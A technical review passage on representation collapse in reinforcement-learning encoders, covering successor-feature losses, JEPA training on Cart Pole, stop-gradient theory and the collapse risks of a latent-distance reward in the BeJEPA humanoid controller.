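The studies of ROT and FISH measured how well the agents behaved, but not whether their embeddings were merging. Research on successor features has measured this. Successor features help an agent reuse what it has learned when the reward changes, but the usual loss for learning them from images has a collapsed solution.

The method splits the reward into two parts. An encoder gives each state a vector of features φ(s), and a weight vector w says how much each feature is worth, so the reward for arriving in s is φ(s)·w. A second network predicts the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the discounted total of the features the agent will meet after taking action a in state s. The expected return is then

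Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose one feature counts coins and another counts falls, with weights 1 and −5. If the agent expects a discounted total of 3 coins and 0.2 falls, Q is 3 − 1 = 2. If the designer then changes the weight on falls to −20, Q becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the agent can compute this without relearning ψ.

The encoder determines a latent-distance reward, whereas with successor features the environment supplies the reward, and φ and w only have to fit it. The two failures are still of the same kind because φ plays the role of the reward in the definition of ψ, as Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Successor Features*. Each coordinate of ψ is in effect a critic whose "reward" is a number the encoder produces. If the critic's loss also trains the encoder, training can make the features easier to predict instead of improving the predictions.

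### Constant features with zero loss

Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, start from what they call the canonical loss, which trains φ and ψ together:

½ ‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²

They prove that a collapsed encoder can bring this loss to zero. If φ is the same vector c₁ in every state, and ψ is the same vector c₂ for every state and action, the error is c₁ + γc₂ − c₂, which is zero when c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂.

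For example, with γ = 0.99, c₁ could be (0.6, 0.8) and c₂ could be (60, 80). The target for every transition is then (0.6, 0.8) + 0.99 · (60, 80) = (60, 80), which is what the network predicts. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so scaling all features to length 1 rules out zero features but still allows constant ones.

As with the critic loss for a distance reward, training may not find the collapsed solution, and other features can satisfy the same equation. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) uses features whose expected value is multiplied by a fixed factor λ at each step. The successor feature is then the feature divided by 1 − γλ. A constant feature has λ = 1, which gives c₂ = c₁/(1 − γ), the same relation as in the proof. Unlike the other solutions, the constant one satisfies the equation for every policy and every environment.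 Like a collapsed distance reward, it leaves no error when the next state is random.

In *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018) had already warned that an agent might reach zero loss by setting all its features to zero, a particular concern when rewards are sparse. They stopped the successor loss from changing the encoder and also trained the encoder to help predict the next video frame.

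### Measurements in two rooms

Chua and colleagues trained an agent with the canonical loss on a single task in a two-room grid world. The agent performed suboptimally, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of successor features rose toward 1 during training. The successor features also clustered worse with the canonical loss. They had a lower silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next one, and a higher Davies–Bouldin score, which measures how wide clusters are compared with the gaps between them. Chua and colleagues show these results in plots and don't give exact values in the text.

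High cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence of collapse. Successor features sum the features expected over a long future, and two states in the same small environment share much of that future. This shared part can bring the cosine close to 1 even if the encoder gives the states distinct features. The clustering scores help because, in their usual Euclidean form, adding the same vector to every point doesn't change them. Together with the poor performance, they make collapse the most likely explanation.

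These measurements concern ψ, not φ, but if ψ is the same everywhere, the canonical loss can reach zero only if φ is constant too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a critic-style loss can collapse an encoder that produces its own targets, though it does not test a goal distance.

### Reward prediction and features near zero

When almost every reward is zero, features of zero predict almost every reward correctly. Chua and colleagues say that reward prediction can therefore drive features toward zero, and they cite an experiment in *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Ashley and colleagues, 2020) as an illustration.

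Ma and colleagues trained agents to reach goals in a grid of rooms, using a hidden layer of the network as φ. One version combined a Q-learning loss with λ times the successor loss. The other replaced the Q-learning loss with reward prediction. The Q-learning version reached its goals considerably more often under all three reward schemes. They explain that predicting rewards gives the agent less information about which action to choose than predicting returns does. They measured the share of episodes that reached the goal and do not report any features going to zero.

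Zero features would have predicted a reward of zero, which was wrong for nearly every step because the agents lost at least 0.1 on each step before the goal. Constant features are a more plausible failure under the simplest reward scheme, where a prediction of −0.1 is right for every step but the last.

Slow learning of the successor features, rather than collapse, may also explain the result. Reward prediction does not train ψ, so in the second version only the successor loss trained it, with a weight λ between 0.01 and 10⁻⁸. The project page for *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* makes a weaker claim than the paper, describing features going to zero as "a possible issue" when rewards are sparse.

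An earlier version of the system, described in *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wen and Bengio, 2018), avoided this risk. It first trained φ as part of an autoencoder, and reward prediction then changed only the weights w.

### Two losses and a stop-gradient

Chua and colleagues' own agent, Simple SF, drops the canonical loss and uses two others:

- Reward prediction: ½ [r − φ(s′)·w]², which trains only w
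- Q-learning: ½ [r + γ max ψ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w]², which trains ψ and the encoder

In Simple SF, the features φ are the encoder's output scaled to length 1. A stop-gradient on φ keeps the reward-prediction loss from changing the encoder, so the encoder learns only from Q-learning. DISCERN trains its encoder in much the same way, but it computes its reward from the encoder's features, while Simple SF receives its reward from the environment.

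Chua and colleagues also argue that their losses lead to true successor features. They show that if φ and w predict the reward accurately, the Q-learning gradient is approximately the canonical gradient projected onto w. This does not guarantee that the whole vector ψ is correct. If w = (1, 0), for instance, the second coordinate of ψ could take any value without changing Q, so the loss would not correct it.

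The repair was tested in Four Rooms, a 3D environment where the agent earns 1 for reaching one coloured box and loses 1 for reaching another. The agent learned less well when the stop-gradient was removed. Unlike the studies of FuN and DISCERN, this ablation isolates the stop-gradient, but it measures returns rather than the similarity of the features.

Simple SF's features also cannot go to zero, because they are scaled to length 1. If the ablated agent kept that step, its encoder must have failed in some other way, possibly through a partial collapse. Reward prediction in Four Rooms needs only three different outputs, for the good box, the bad box and everywhere else. Its gradient would therefore allow all the unrewarded states to merge, while Q-learning would push them apart.

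### Reconstruction and orthogonality

Other agents protect the features with an additional loss. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an early example, DSR, which learns its features by predicting rewards and reconstructing the observation, and trains the successor features separately. Chua and colleagues compared Simple SF with an agent that reconstructs the next image and with one that uses an orthogonality loss:

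‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖² + (φ(s)·φ(s′))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s′)‖²

Here s and s′ are two states drawn at random from memory, and training minimizes the average. The first term pulls consecutive states together, and the second pushes random pairs toward right angles. For features of length 1, a constant encoder has a loss of −1. An encoder that gives each of two equal rooms its own perpendicular vector has a loss of about −1.5 if the agent rarely crosses between them. Training therefore favours separating the rooms.

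Each agent learned two tasks in turn and then repeated both, with five runs per condition. When the researchers emptied the replay buffer whenever the task changed, Simple SF learned at least as well as the other agents in the grid worlds and Four Rooms, and the two extra losses often slowed learning. Simple SF also did best in simulated running tasks. Its advantage was less consistent when the agents kept their old experience. In one grid world with a full overhead view, the orthogonality agent started slowly but ended slightly ahead.

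The researchers also compared the learned successor features with the exact successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state. These are the average rank correlations after training in a grid world with a central wall:

| Agent | Partial view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Orthogonality loss | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.29 | 0.10 |
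| Fixed random features | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Canonical, reward and Q-learning losses together | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Reconstruction did poorly with the full view, where moving the agent changes only a few pixels. An encoder can then ignore the agent's position and still reconstruct most of the image. This limits how well reconstruction protects systems such as RIG from collapse.

The agent in the last row kept the canonical loss, yet its successor features correlated with the exact values about as well as Simple SF's in the partial view, so adding losses tied to the environment's reward can apparently keep the canonical loss from collapsing the encoder. But the agent learned more slowly in Four Rooms and less stably in the grid worlds.

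### The environment's reward as an anchor

Q-learning can keep the features of different states distinct, as a short corridor shows. An agent moves right through three states and earns a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With a collapsed encoder, the network would give all three states the same value v. The error would then be 0.9v − v on the first two moves, which is zero only if v = 0, and 1 − v on the last move, which is zero only if v = 1. No single value makes all three errors zero, so training can lower the loss by separating the states.

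This anchor is only as strong as the differences in reward that the agent has seen. Before the agent finds any reward, predicting zero everywhere fits every transition, so the loss does not require the features to differ. When Machado and colleagues removed the frame prediction in *Montezuma's Revenge* and left Q-learning to train the encoder, the average score fell from 1,395 to 100. They ran only four seeds and did not measure the features, but the result suggests that a stop-gradient and a rare reward may not be enough to keep the features distinct.

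If the reward is a distance between embeddings, it no longer prevents collapse, because a constant encoder makes every reward zero and, with w = 0, makes both of Simple SF's losses zero too. The stop-gradient on reward prediction would not help, because Q-learning would still train the encoder, and the encoder would determine the next reward. A designer would have to detach the encoder from the Q-learning loss too, or add a loss whose targets the encoder cannot change, such as the original images.

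Collapse is also easier to notice when the reward comes from the environment. If Simple SF's encoder collapsed, the agent would probably collect less reward, and its learning curve would drop. If the reward were instead a goal distance computed by the encoder, collapse would produce a perfect score on the curve.

Some rewards depend on learned features but do not increase when those features collapse. Machado and colleagues' agent earns an exploration bonus of 1 divided by the sum of ψ's coordinates. The features are never negative and always add up to 1, so with γ = 0.99 the sum of ψ's coordinates approaches 100 in every state and the bonus approaches 0.01, whether or not the encoder has collapsed.

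### Later use of Simple SF

Two papers from 2026 build on Simple SF or test it, but they compare methods on forgetting and adaptation, not collapse. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026), the agent keeps both losses and the stop-gradient while the environment changes gradually, for example as a simulated robot's mass varies. Adding a mechanism that slows changes to the successor features over several timescales improved the agent's performance. The stop-gradient does not provide this kind of stability because Q-learning can still change the encoder.

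Côté-Gauthier and colleagues ran Simple SF on a version of one of the original grid worlds, switching between two goals every 250,000 steps. Simple SF lost most of its return at each switch, as did DQN, an ordinary Q-learning agent. This weakens the case that Simple SF carries knowledge between tasks, although the original experiments allowed a million steps per task. The test is also not fully independent, because Doina Precup co-wrote both papers.

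Their own agents kept a nearly maximal return across the switches. These agents compute φ from a map of possible moves and obtain ψ by multiplying each feature by a constant, so they have no trainable encoder to collapse. But they need their current cell as input, whereas Simple SF learns from images.

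## JEPA on Cart Pole: collapse when the RL gradient is cut off

RIG and FISH do not use the RL loss to train the encoder that computes their reward. In a small experiment on a different kind of agent, the same precaution made the encoder collapse. In *JEPA for RL*, Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025) trained agents on images of Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright.

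An image in this task contains 720,000 numbers, but four numbers describe the true state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Kenneweg and colleagues compress the images with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed by Yann LeCun. A JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels, so its encoder can ignore irrelevant details. But it has no decoder to penalize constant output, so it can collapse to the constant solution of route (c).

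The encoder reads the last three frames and outputs a vector of 64 numbers. A small predictor uses this vector and the agent's action to predict the embedding of the three frames that end one step later. A target encoder computes the embedding that the predictor is trained to match. Its weights start equal to the encoder's and move 1% of the way toward them at each update. A stop-gradient keeps the loss from changing the target encoder's weights directly. The JEPA loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target embeddings. The actor and critic receive only the encoder's output and learn with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method.

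Kenneweg and colleagues also tried a regularizer, an extra loss that favours varied embeddings:

L = −min(1, average variance of the 64 coordinates across a batch)

A constant encoder has a regularization loss of 0, and the lowest possible value is −1.

### Four ways to train the encoder

Each condition had five runs of 100,000 steps. Kenneweg and colleagues plotted the returns as curves and gave no final scores, so the results below are rankings.

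| Losses that train the encoder | Embeddings | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Variance between 0 and 1 | Limited improvement |
| JEPA, actor and critic | Reasonable variance | Best: rose much faster and did not level off |
| JEPA only | Collapsed | Never rose |
| JEPA and regularizer | No collapse | Rose, but much more slowly than with actor and critic gradients |

In the third condition, the actor and critic still trained, but a stop-gradient kept their losses from changing the encoder. The encoder then mapped all inputs to the same embedding. Kenneweg and colleagues detect collapse by the variance across a batch, which drops below 10⁻⁷. Some encoders recovered with longer training.

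This collapse happened even though the JEPA loss used a target encoder and a stop-gradient. Mo and Tong likewise report that a moving-average target did not reliably prevent complete collapse in I-JEPA, an image model. In the fourth condition, the agent learned without RL gradients once another loss kept the embeddings apart, so RL gradients are not essential. Kenneweg and colleagues did not combine the regularizer with the RL gradients, so we don't know whether doing so would have improved the best agent further.

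The regularizer gives only partial protection because it averages the variance over coordinates. An embedding with one coordinate of variance 64 and 63 constant coordinates would satisfy it completely.

The JEPA loss was low in the collapsed runs, so it did not reveal the collapse. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports a similar case in LeWM, a JEPA world model. Removing the regularizer cut prediction error by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths, but planning success on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the largest drop is far too big to be noise.

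### Why the source of the reward matters

In Cart Pole, the environment gives a reward of 1 for every frame the pole is upright, so a state close to a fall is worth less than one with the pole balanced. As with Simple SF, the critic loss therefore favors keeping their embeddings apart. The actor also needs distinct embeddings, because with a constant input it cannot push left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right.

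Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*. They train an encoder with two losses, one for predicting the next embedding and one for predicting a fixed function of the observation, such as the reward. If the environment is deterministic and both losses reach zero, two observations whose rewards differ, either immediately or after the same sequence of actions, must have different embeddings. If their embeddings were equal, the predictor would give both the same future embeddings, and the reward predictor would be wrong for at least one of them.

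They tested this on images of zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes one object and only one particular count earns a reward. If that count is four, images of one and two objects both earn nothing, but adding two objects earns a reward only when starting from two. The encoder therefore has to separate all nine counts, and it did form nine clusters. It formed about three coarse groups with reward prediction alone and collapsed to a single cluster with embedding prediction alone. The system used no stop-gradient or target encoder, so only reward prediction prevented the collapse.

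The theorem applies only when the encoder cannot change the reward. With a latent-distance reward, a constant encoder could reduce both losses to zero, as it could for Simple SF. The advice to detach the encoder is consistent with the Cart Pole result because the two concern different sources of reward.

| Losses that train the encoder | Reward from the environment | Reward from distances between the encoder's own embeddings |
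|---|---|---|
| RL loss only | Differences in return help keep states apart (Simple SF) | A constant encoder can bring the critic loss to zero |
| Embedding prediction only | The encoder can collapse, and the return stays low (Cart Pole) | The encoder can collapse, and the reward reaches its maximum |
| RL loss and embedding prediction | Best result on Cart Pole | A constant encoder can satisfy both losses |
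| A loss that penalizes constant output | The agent learns, but more slowly (Cart Pole with the regularizer) | Embeddings stay distinct, but the reward can drift (RIG) |
| None after pretraining | The policy's input stays fixed | The reward stays fixed (FISH) |

The first three entries for distance rewards are derived, not measured. An agent can also use separate encoders for the policy and the reward, so that the RL loss trains only the policy's encoder.

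Targets other than rewards can also keep an encoder from collapsing. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes an imitation agent that jointly predicts future embeddings and the expert's actions. Its training puts a stop-gradient on the future embeddings and relies on the action loss to prevent collapse. The encoder cannot change the recorded actions, so a constant embedding would predict them badly.

### A stop-gradient on the prediction target

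A stop-gradient on the target keeps each update from lowering the JEPA loss by moving the target toward the prediction, although the target still changes as the encoder learns.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let a number o halve on average at each step, with random noise that keeps its variance at 1. The encoder multiplies o by w, and the predictor multiplies the embedding by p. The average squared error is

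w²(p² − p + 1)

For a given w, the best predictor has p = 0.5, and the noise leaves an error of 0.75w². If gradients also flow through the target, training can reduce this error by shrinking w. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.85, so after 20 updates the embeddings are at 4% of their original size.

With a stop-gradient on the target, which still uses the latest value of w, the slope of the loss with respect to w becomes p(2p − 1)w. At p = 0.5 the slope is zero, so w doesn't change. Keeping w constant this way requires a well-fitted predictor. At p = 0.9, its predictions are too large, so each update multiplies w by about 0.93. At p = 0.1, they are too small, so w grows slowly.

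Collapse remains a solution in either case, since w = 0 still gives zero error. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant encoder is also still a global minimum for a large image model with a stop-gradient on the target, because the predictor can ignore its input and output the constant. The stop-gradient changes the path training takes but doesn't move the minimum.

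*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) analyses that path. It shows that training with a stop-gradient or a moving-average target does not minimize the original loss, or any other smooth function. In the linear case, minimizing the original loss without either device always leads to collapse, while the end points of training with either one are generally stable.

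### The theorem for linear encoders

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove that a stop-gradient prevents this kind of collapse in reinforcement learning under five assumptions:

- The encoder is linear. It computes z = φᵀh, where h lists the most recent observations and actions and each column of φ holds the weights for one coordinate of the embedding.
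- The predictor is linear too, and outputs θᵀz plus a term for the action.
- The loss is the squared prediction error with a stop-gradient on the target, and no RL loss trains the encoder.
- The predictor is always at a stationary point for the current encoder, meaning that the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero.
- Training moves continuously instead of in separate steps.

Under these assumptions, the matrix φᵀφ never changes. Its entries are the squared lengths of the columns of φ and the dot products between them. If the columns start at right angles with length 1, they stay that way, so the embedding cannot shrink to a point and its coordinates cannot become copies of one another.

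The proof compares two gradients. Let δ be the prediction error and let G = E[hδᵀ], which measures how the errors vary with the encoder's inputs. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradient for the predictor's weights θ is φᵀG, and the gradient for the encoder is Gθᵀ. The argument then has three steps:

1. The predictor is at a stationary point, so φᵀG = 0.
2. The encoder moves in the direction −Gθᵀ. Multiplying this by φᵀ gives −φᵀGθᵀ, which is also zero. Every column of φ therefore moves at right angles to all the columns.
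3. Continuous movement at right angles leaves the lengths and dot products unchanged, so φᵀφ stays constant.

The argument holds whether the target comes from the current encoder or a moving average of it, as long as no gradient passes through the target. If gradient does pass through, the encoder's gradient has an extra term, and the second step of the argument fails.

The Cart Pole collapse does not contradict the theorem, because the encoder was a nonlinear network trained in finite steps, and its predictor was not necessarily well fitted at each step. Kenneweg and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered. Ni and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for nonlinear models, and they do not analyse training that combines the prediction loss with an RL loss.

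Some designers try to stay close to the assumption about the predictor. *JEDI* (2026), a world model for Atari games, trains its encoder at 0.3 times the learning rate of the network that predicts the encoder's embeddings. It also applies a stop-gradient to the target. The stated purpose of both choices is to reduce collapse.

### Online, detached and moving-average targets

Ni and colleagues compared three kinds of target. An online target lets gradients flow into the encoder. A detached target uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient. A moving-average target uses a separate target encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the current encoder's weights. In all three cases, the encoder still learns from the prediction side of the loss.

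The first experiments used linear encoders with two-dimensional embeddings on two small tasks, with 100 random seeds. Later experiments used neural networks on simulated robots and on 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards. The measure for the networks was the rank of a batch of embeddings, which is the number of independent directions the embeddings span.

| Target | Linear encoders | Simulated robots | Grid worlds |
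|---|---|---|---|
| Online | The two columns became far more alike | Rank fell from 50 to a low value, with lower returns | Lowest rank |
| Detached | Columns stayed nearly perpendicular | Rank fell less, with higher returns | Rank declined |
| Moving average | Columns stayed nearly perpendicular | Rank fell less, with higher returns | Rank held |

For linear encoders, the similarity between columns was several orders of magnitude lower with either stop-gradient target than with the online one. The theorem does not cover the robot and grid-world experiments, because an RL loss also trained those encoders. Their results support its main prediction, but it does not explain why the moving average did better than the detached target in the grid worlds.

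The environment's reward did not always prevent a loss of rank. In the grid worlds, a Q-learning agent without any prediction loss also lost rank. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the rare rewards. They describe how the embeddings of CRAR, an earlier agent with online targets, similarly collapsed when rewards were scarce. CRAR's designers added a loss that pushes the embeddings of different states apart.

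Ni and colleagues also tested a version in which reward prediction and embedding prediction trained the encoder, but Q-learning could not change it. In the grid worlds, this did much worse than letting Q-learning train the encoder alongside the prediction loss. This agrees with the Cart Pole result, which also used rewards from the environment.

### Noise behind healthy statistics

The theorem guarantees that the columns of φ stay apart, but not which inputs they depend on. An encoder that depends only on camera noise could have the same φᵀφ as one that depends on the agent's position. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a stop-gradient can allow this, and calls the failure "signal collapse".

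Their analysis also uses a linear encoder and predictor. Without a stop-gradient, the loss penalizes any part of the next embedding that the model cannot predict, so training suppresses noise. With a stop-gradient, the target is fixed during each update, so this penalty no longer pushes the encoder to drop noise. Training instead favors inputs that seem to predict the target. In a finite recording, unrelated noise at successive steps is correlated by chance, with a strength of roughly σ²√(d/T) for noise level σ, d observed numbers and T frames. If these chance correlations are stronger than the real ones, training can select the noise.

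Ren and colleagues prove that one cannot reliably detect this from the variances and correlations of the embedding. They compare an encoder that reads the true state with one that reads only noise. The covariances of the two embeddings differ only in overall scale, and rescaling the second embedding removes that difference. A linear probe, a simple model that predicts the true state from the embedding, can distinguish the two encoders. With σ = 0.3, it explains 92% of the state's variance for the first encoder and none for the second. The probe has to be tested on new data, because it can fit chance patterns in the training recording.

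In a test with a point moving around a circle, the encoder received 32 noisy numbers per frame. Stop-gradient training recovered the circle worst when recordings were short and the point moved fast. The formula explains why longer recordings help, but it gives a chance correlation of only about 0.03 for the shortest recording, 250 frames. If the state has a variance of 1, as in the proof, the real correlation is about 30 times as strong, so something else probably contributed to the failure. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis does not predict the effect of speed.

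Their planning experiments test goal distances more directly, because the planner chooses actions that reduce the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image. They compared a stop-gradient with a variance floor, a regularizer that penalizes embeddings with too little spread in any direction. The table gives success rates averaged over six training runs, and the maze results are for distant goals.

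| Task | Stop-gradient | Both | Variance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze, seen from above | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Larger maze, seen from above | 71.6% | 62.7% | 81.3% |
| U-shaped maze, first-person view | 42.0% | 38.3% | 90.4% |
| Larger maze, first-person view | 21.2% | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 80.4% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Pushing a block | 44.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% |

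With a stop-gradient, smooth routes through the mazes often became jagged in the embedding space, so a step toward the goal could increase the measured distance. The variance floor gave smoother routes, but its embeddings could leave out objects that rarely move, such as the block, because their movements are hard to predict. The stop-gradient embeddings often contained the right information but arranged it so that distance was a poor guide to progress toward the goal, so these results do not show that the encoders were reading noise.

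The collapse was clearer when Ren and colleagues made the predictor copy the current embedding by default and learn only the change. On the cube task, this lowered the stop-gradient model's success from 80.4% to 51.4%, and its embeddings lost all information about the cube. An embedding that barely changes is easy to predict by copying, and the stop-gradient did not prevent the encoder from learning one.

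The best protection against collapse also depends on the system. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) studies models that predict both future images and robot actions. Without protection, the effective rank of their embeddings fell to nearly one. A moving-average target worked better for these models than regularizers that push the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution. In Ren and colleagues' first-person mazes, however, one such regularizer worked better than the stop-gradient.

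With a latent-distance reward, signal collapse would be harder to notice than ordinary collapse. The embeddings would vary normally and the reward would differ from state to state, but the reward would measure the distance between embeddings of noise. Detecting this would require an outside check, such as probing the embeddings for the true state or measuring the physical distance to the goal.

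## BeJEPA: a distance reward on a live encoder in a humanoid robot

*BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 actuated joints. The controller's policy trains on a latent-distance reward while the encoder that defines the distance keeps learning. Each goal specifies the posture of the whole body and its position and heading in the room. *BFM-Zero* describes an earlier controller for the same robot that also places goals in a learned space, but that controller's features describe the body relative to itself and omit position and heading.

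BeJEPA trains in 4,096 simulated environments at once. Its encoder e reads the simulated robot's full state, not images, and outputs a vector of d = 256 numbers scaled to length √d = 16. The reward is the dot product of the state and goal embeddings:

r(s, g) = e(s) · e(g) = d − ½‖e(s) − e(g)‖²

The two forms are equal because both vectors have squared length d, so the squared distance between them is 2d − 2 e(s)·e(g). Maximizing the reward is therefore the same as minimizing the distance. The reward is 256 times the cosine similarity, so its maximum is 256. Training cannot raise the reward by shrinking the vectors, but it can still do so by turning them toward each other.

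### Which losses change the encoder

A robot that has to stand one metre to its left must first leave the standing posture to take a step, which can lower its reward. BeJEPA therefore judges an action by the states that follow it. One network, Dynamic (D), predicts the next embedding from the current embedding z and an action. Another, Successor (S), predicts a successor feature, here a discounted average of the embeddings that the policy will pass through on the way to the goal. The value of an action combines the two:

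Q(z, a, g) = [(1 − γ)z + γ S(D(z, a), e(g))] · e(g)

The discount factor γ is 0.98. Writing sg for a stop-gradient and S′ for a lagged copy of Successor, the losses for the two predictors are

‖D(z_t, a_t) − sg[z_{t+1}]‖²

‖S(z_t, e(g)) − sg[(1 − γ)z_t + γ S′(z_{t+1}, e(g))]‖²

The training algorithm routes the gradients as follows:

| Loss | Networks it trains | Gradient to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
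| One-step prediction | Dynamic and encoder | Through the current embedding, not the target |
| Successor prediction | Successor and encoder | Through the current embedding as input, not the target |
| Redundancy penalty | Encoder | Yes |
| Wrist readout | Readout and encoder | Yes |
| Position and heading readout | Readout | None |
| Copying the embedding from sensor history | A second encoder, for use on the robot | None |
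| Actor loss | Actor | None |

The actor loss combines the action's value with terms for natural motion and physical execution. Its gradient runs back through Successor and Dynamic to the action and then into the actor. As in Dreamer, the optimizer updates only the actor at this step, so these two predictors do not change.

An RL loss still reaches the encoder, because Successor supplies the value estimate and its loss also trains the encoder. This is the shared-layers route, which allows reward drift. The lagged copy S′ stabilizes Successor's targets but not the reward, because BeJEPA has no target encoder and computes the embeddings in those targets with the current encoder.

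The algorithm also reads the goals for Successor's training from memory as vectors. The memory holds 5.12 million transitions, and the algorithm makes 16 updates for each batch of 4,096 new ones, so a stored goal can be 20,000 encoder updates old. The encoder's learning rate falls by a factor of 100 between 50 and 150 million transitions, which should slow the drift late in training.

### A constant encoder earns the maximum reward

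Suppose the encoder gives every state the same vector c, of length 16, and Dynamic and Successor always output c. Dynamic's error is then zero. Successor's target is 0.02c + 0.98c = c, or the current embedding at the end of an episode, which is also c, so its error is zero too. Both prediction losses are therefore at their minimum, and the reward is 256 for every state and goal.

Every action would also have the same value, 256, so the actor would learn only from the terms for natural motion and physical execution. The robot might then move plausibly while ignoring its goal.

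The stop-gradients do not remove this solution, although they can make training less likely to reach it. BeJEPA builds on *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025), which proves a result like Ni and colleagues' for an idealized version of its method with linear predictors. The proof again assumes that the predictors stay at their optimum as the encoder changes. BeJEPA's predictors have a learning rate 30 times its encoder's initial rate, which brings training closer to that condition, but its networks are nonlinear. BeJEPA also omits the lagged encoder copies that TD-JEPA uses.

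### The redundancy penalty and the wrist readout

Two other losses, the redundancy penalty and the wrist readout, have to counteract collapse. Yan and colleagues introduce the penalty to discourage redundant features and the readout to preserve fine control detail. The effect of both losses on collapse follows from their formulas.

The penalty is half the average squared dot product between the embeddings of different states in a batch, multiplied by a weight of 0.0001. The published formula has another term, which is constant when all vectors have the same length. The table shows the penalty's value when the states merge into groups of equal size whose embeddings are at right angles to one another.

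| Number of groups | Average squared dot product | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete collapse) | 65,536 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 32,768 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.013 |

The value in the last row is the lowest possible in 256 dimensions. The penalty therefore discourages complete collapse, but an encoder with only 256 distinct outputs can still minimize it. With such an encoder, any state in a group would earn the maximum reward for a goal in the same group.

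If the program sums squared errors over all 256 coordinates, as the formulas do, a penalty of 3.28 is also small compared with the prediction losses. A complete collapse would lower the total loss whenever the weighted prediction errors exceeded about 3.3, or 0.013 per coordinate, which is just over 1% of a coordinate's average squared value of 1. But training with stop-gradients does not simply minimize the total, so this comparison doesn't predict a collapse.

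The wrist readout is a small network that reconstructs the position, orientation and velocity of the robot's wrists from the embedding. Like the decoder loss in RIG, its loss penalizes a constant embedding. But the wrist data are measured relative to the robot's body, so they are identical for two states that differ only in where the robot stands, and the loss does not push the embeddings of those states apart. The readout for position and heading does not do so either, because it trains on detached embeddings and its gradients never reach the encoder. World position, the main thing BeJEPA adds to a goal, is therefore less protected from collapse than the wrist data.

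Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) tested training without such a penalty in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their encoder learns to predict its own future embeddings from recorded data, with vectors of length √d, a stop-gradient and a target encoder. Without the penalty, the embeddings of different states grew more alike in all four simulated environments, which they call a "mild" form of collapse, and average returns on later tasks were lower. A penalty weight of 0.01 prevented the rise in similarity and improved returns by a statistically significant amount over four seeds.

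Jajoo and colleagues' penalty is twice BeJEPA's plus a constant, so BeJEPA's weight corresponds to 0.00005 on their scale, 200 times smaller than 0.01. Other differences between the systems could offset this gap. Jajoo and colleagues freeze the encoder before training any policy, so no RL loss reaches it, and their system has no wrist readout. Their experiment is evidence that some protection is needed, but it does not show how much BeJEPA needs.

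### If the actor loss also reached the encoder

If the actor loss updated the encoder, the reward would be attached, as in route (a). For a robot standing still with its embedding 60° from the goal's, rotating the two vectors to 10° apart would raise a correctly predicted value from 128 to 252.

How far the vectors would turn depends partly on the scale of the actor loss. In the main text of *BeJEPA*, the loss contains the full dot product, so a complete collapse could lower it by about 250, far more than the 3.28 the redundancy penalty would add. The appendix divides the loss by 256, so a complete collapse could lower it by only about 1.

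With the smaller scale, the penalty could stop the collapse partway. Let m be the average cosine between unrelated states and goals. Raising m from 0 lowers the actor loss by about m and adds about 3.28m² to the penalty, so their sum is lowest near m = 0.15. A robot standing in an unrelated state would then earn about 38 on average instead of 0. This calculation leaves out the wrist readout, which resists merging, and the prediction losses, which can fall as embeddings merge.

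Yan and colleagues do not test BeJEPA without the redundancy penalty or with an actor loss that reaches the encoder. The danger described here is derived from the losses and was not observed in BeJEPA.

A related failure did occur in MPAIL2, another robot-learning system, which imitates demonstrations without access to the demonstrator's actions (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*). A network learns a reward that scores the demonstrations above the robot's own experience. Normally, the encoder trains only on a loss for predicting future embeddings, with a stop-gradient on the target.

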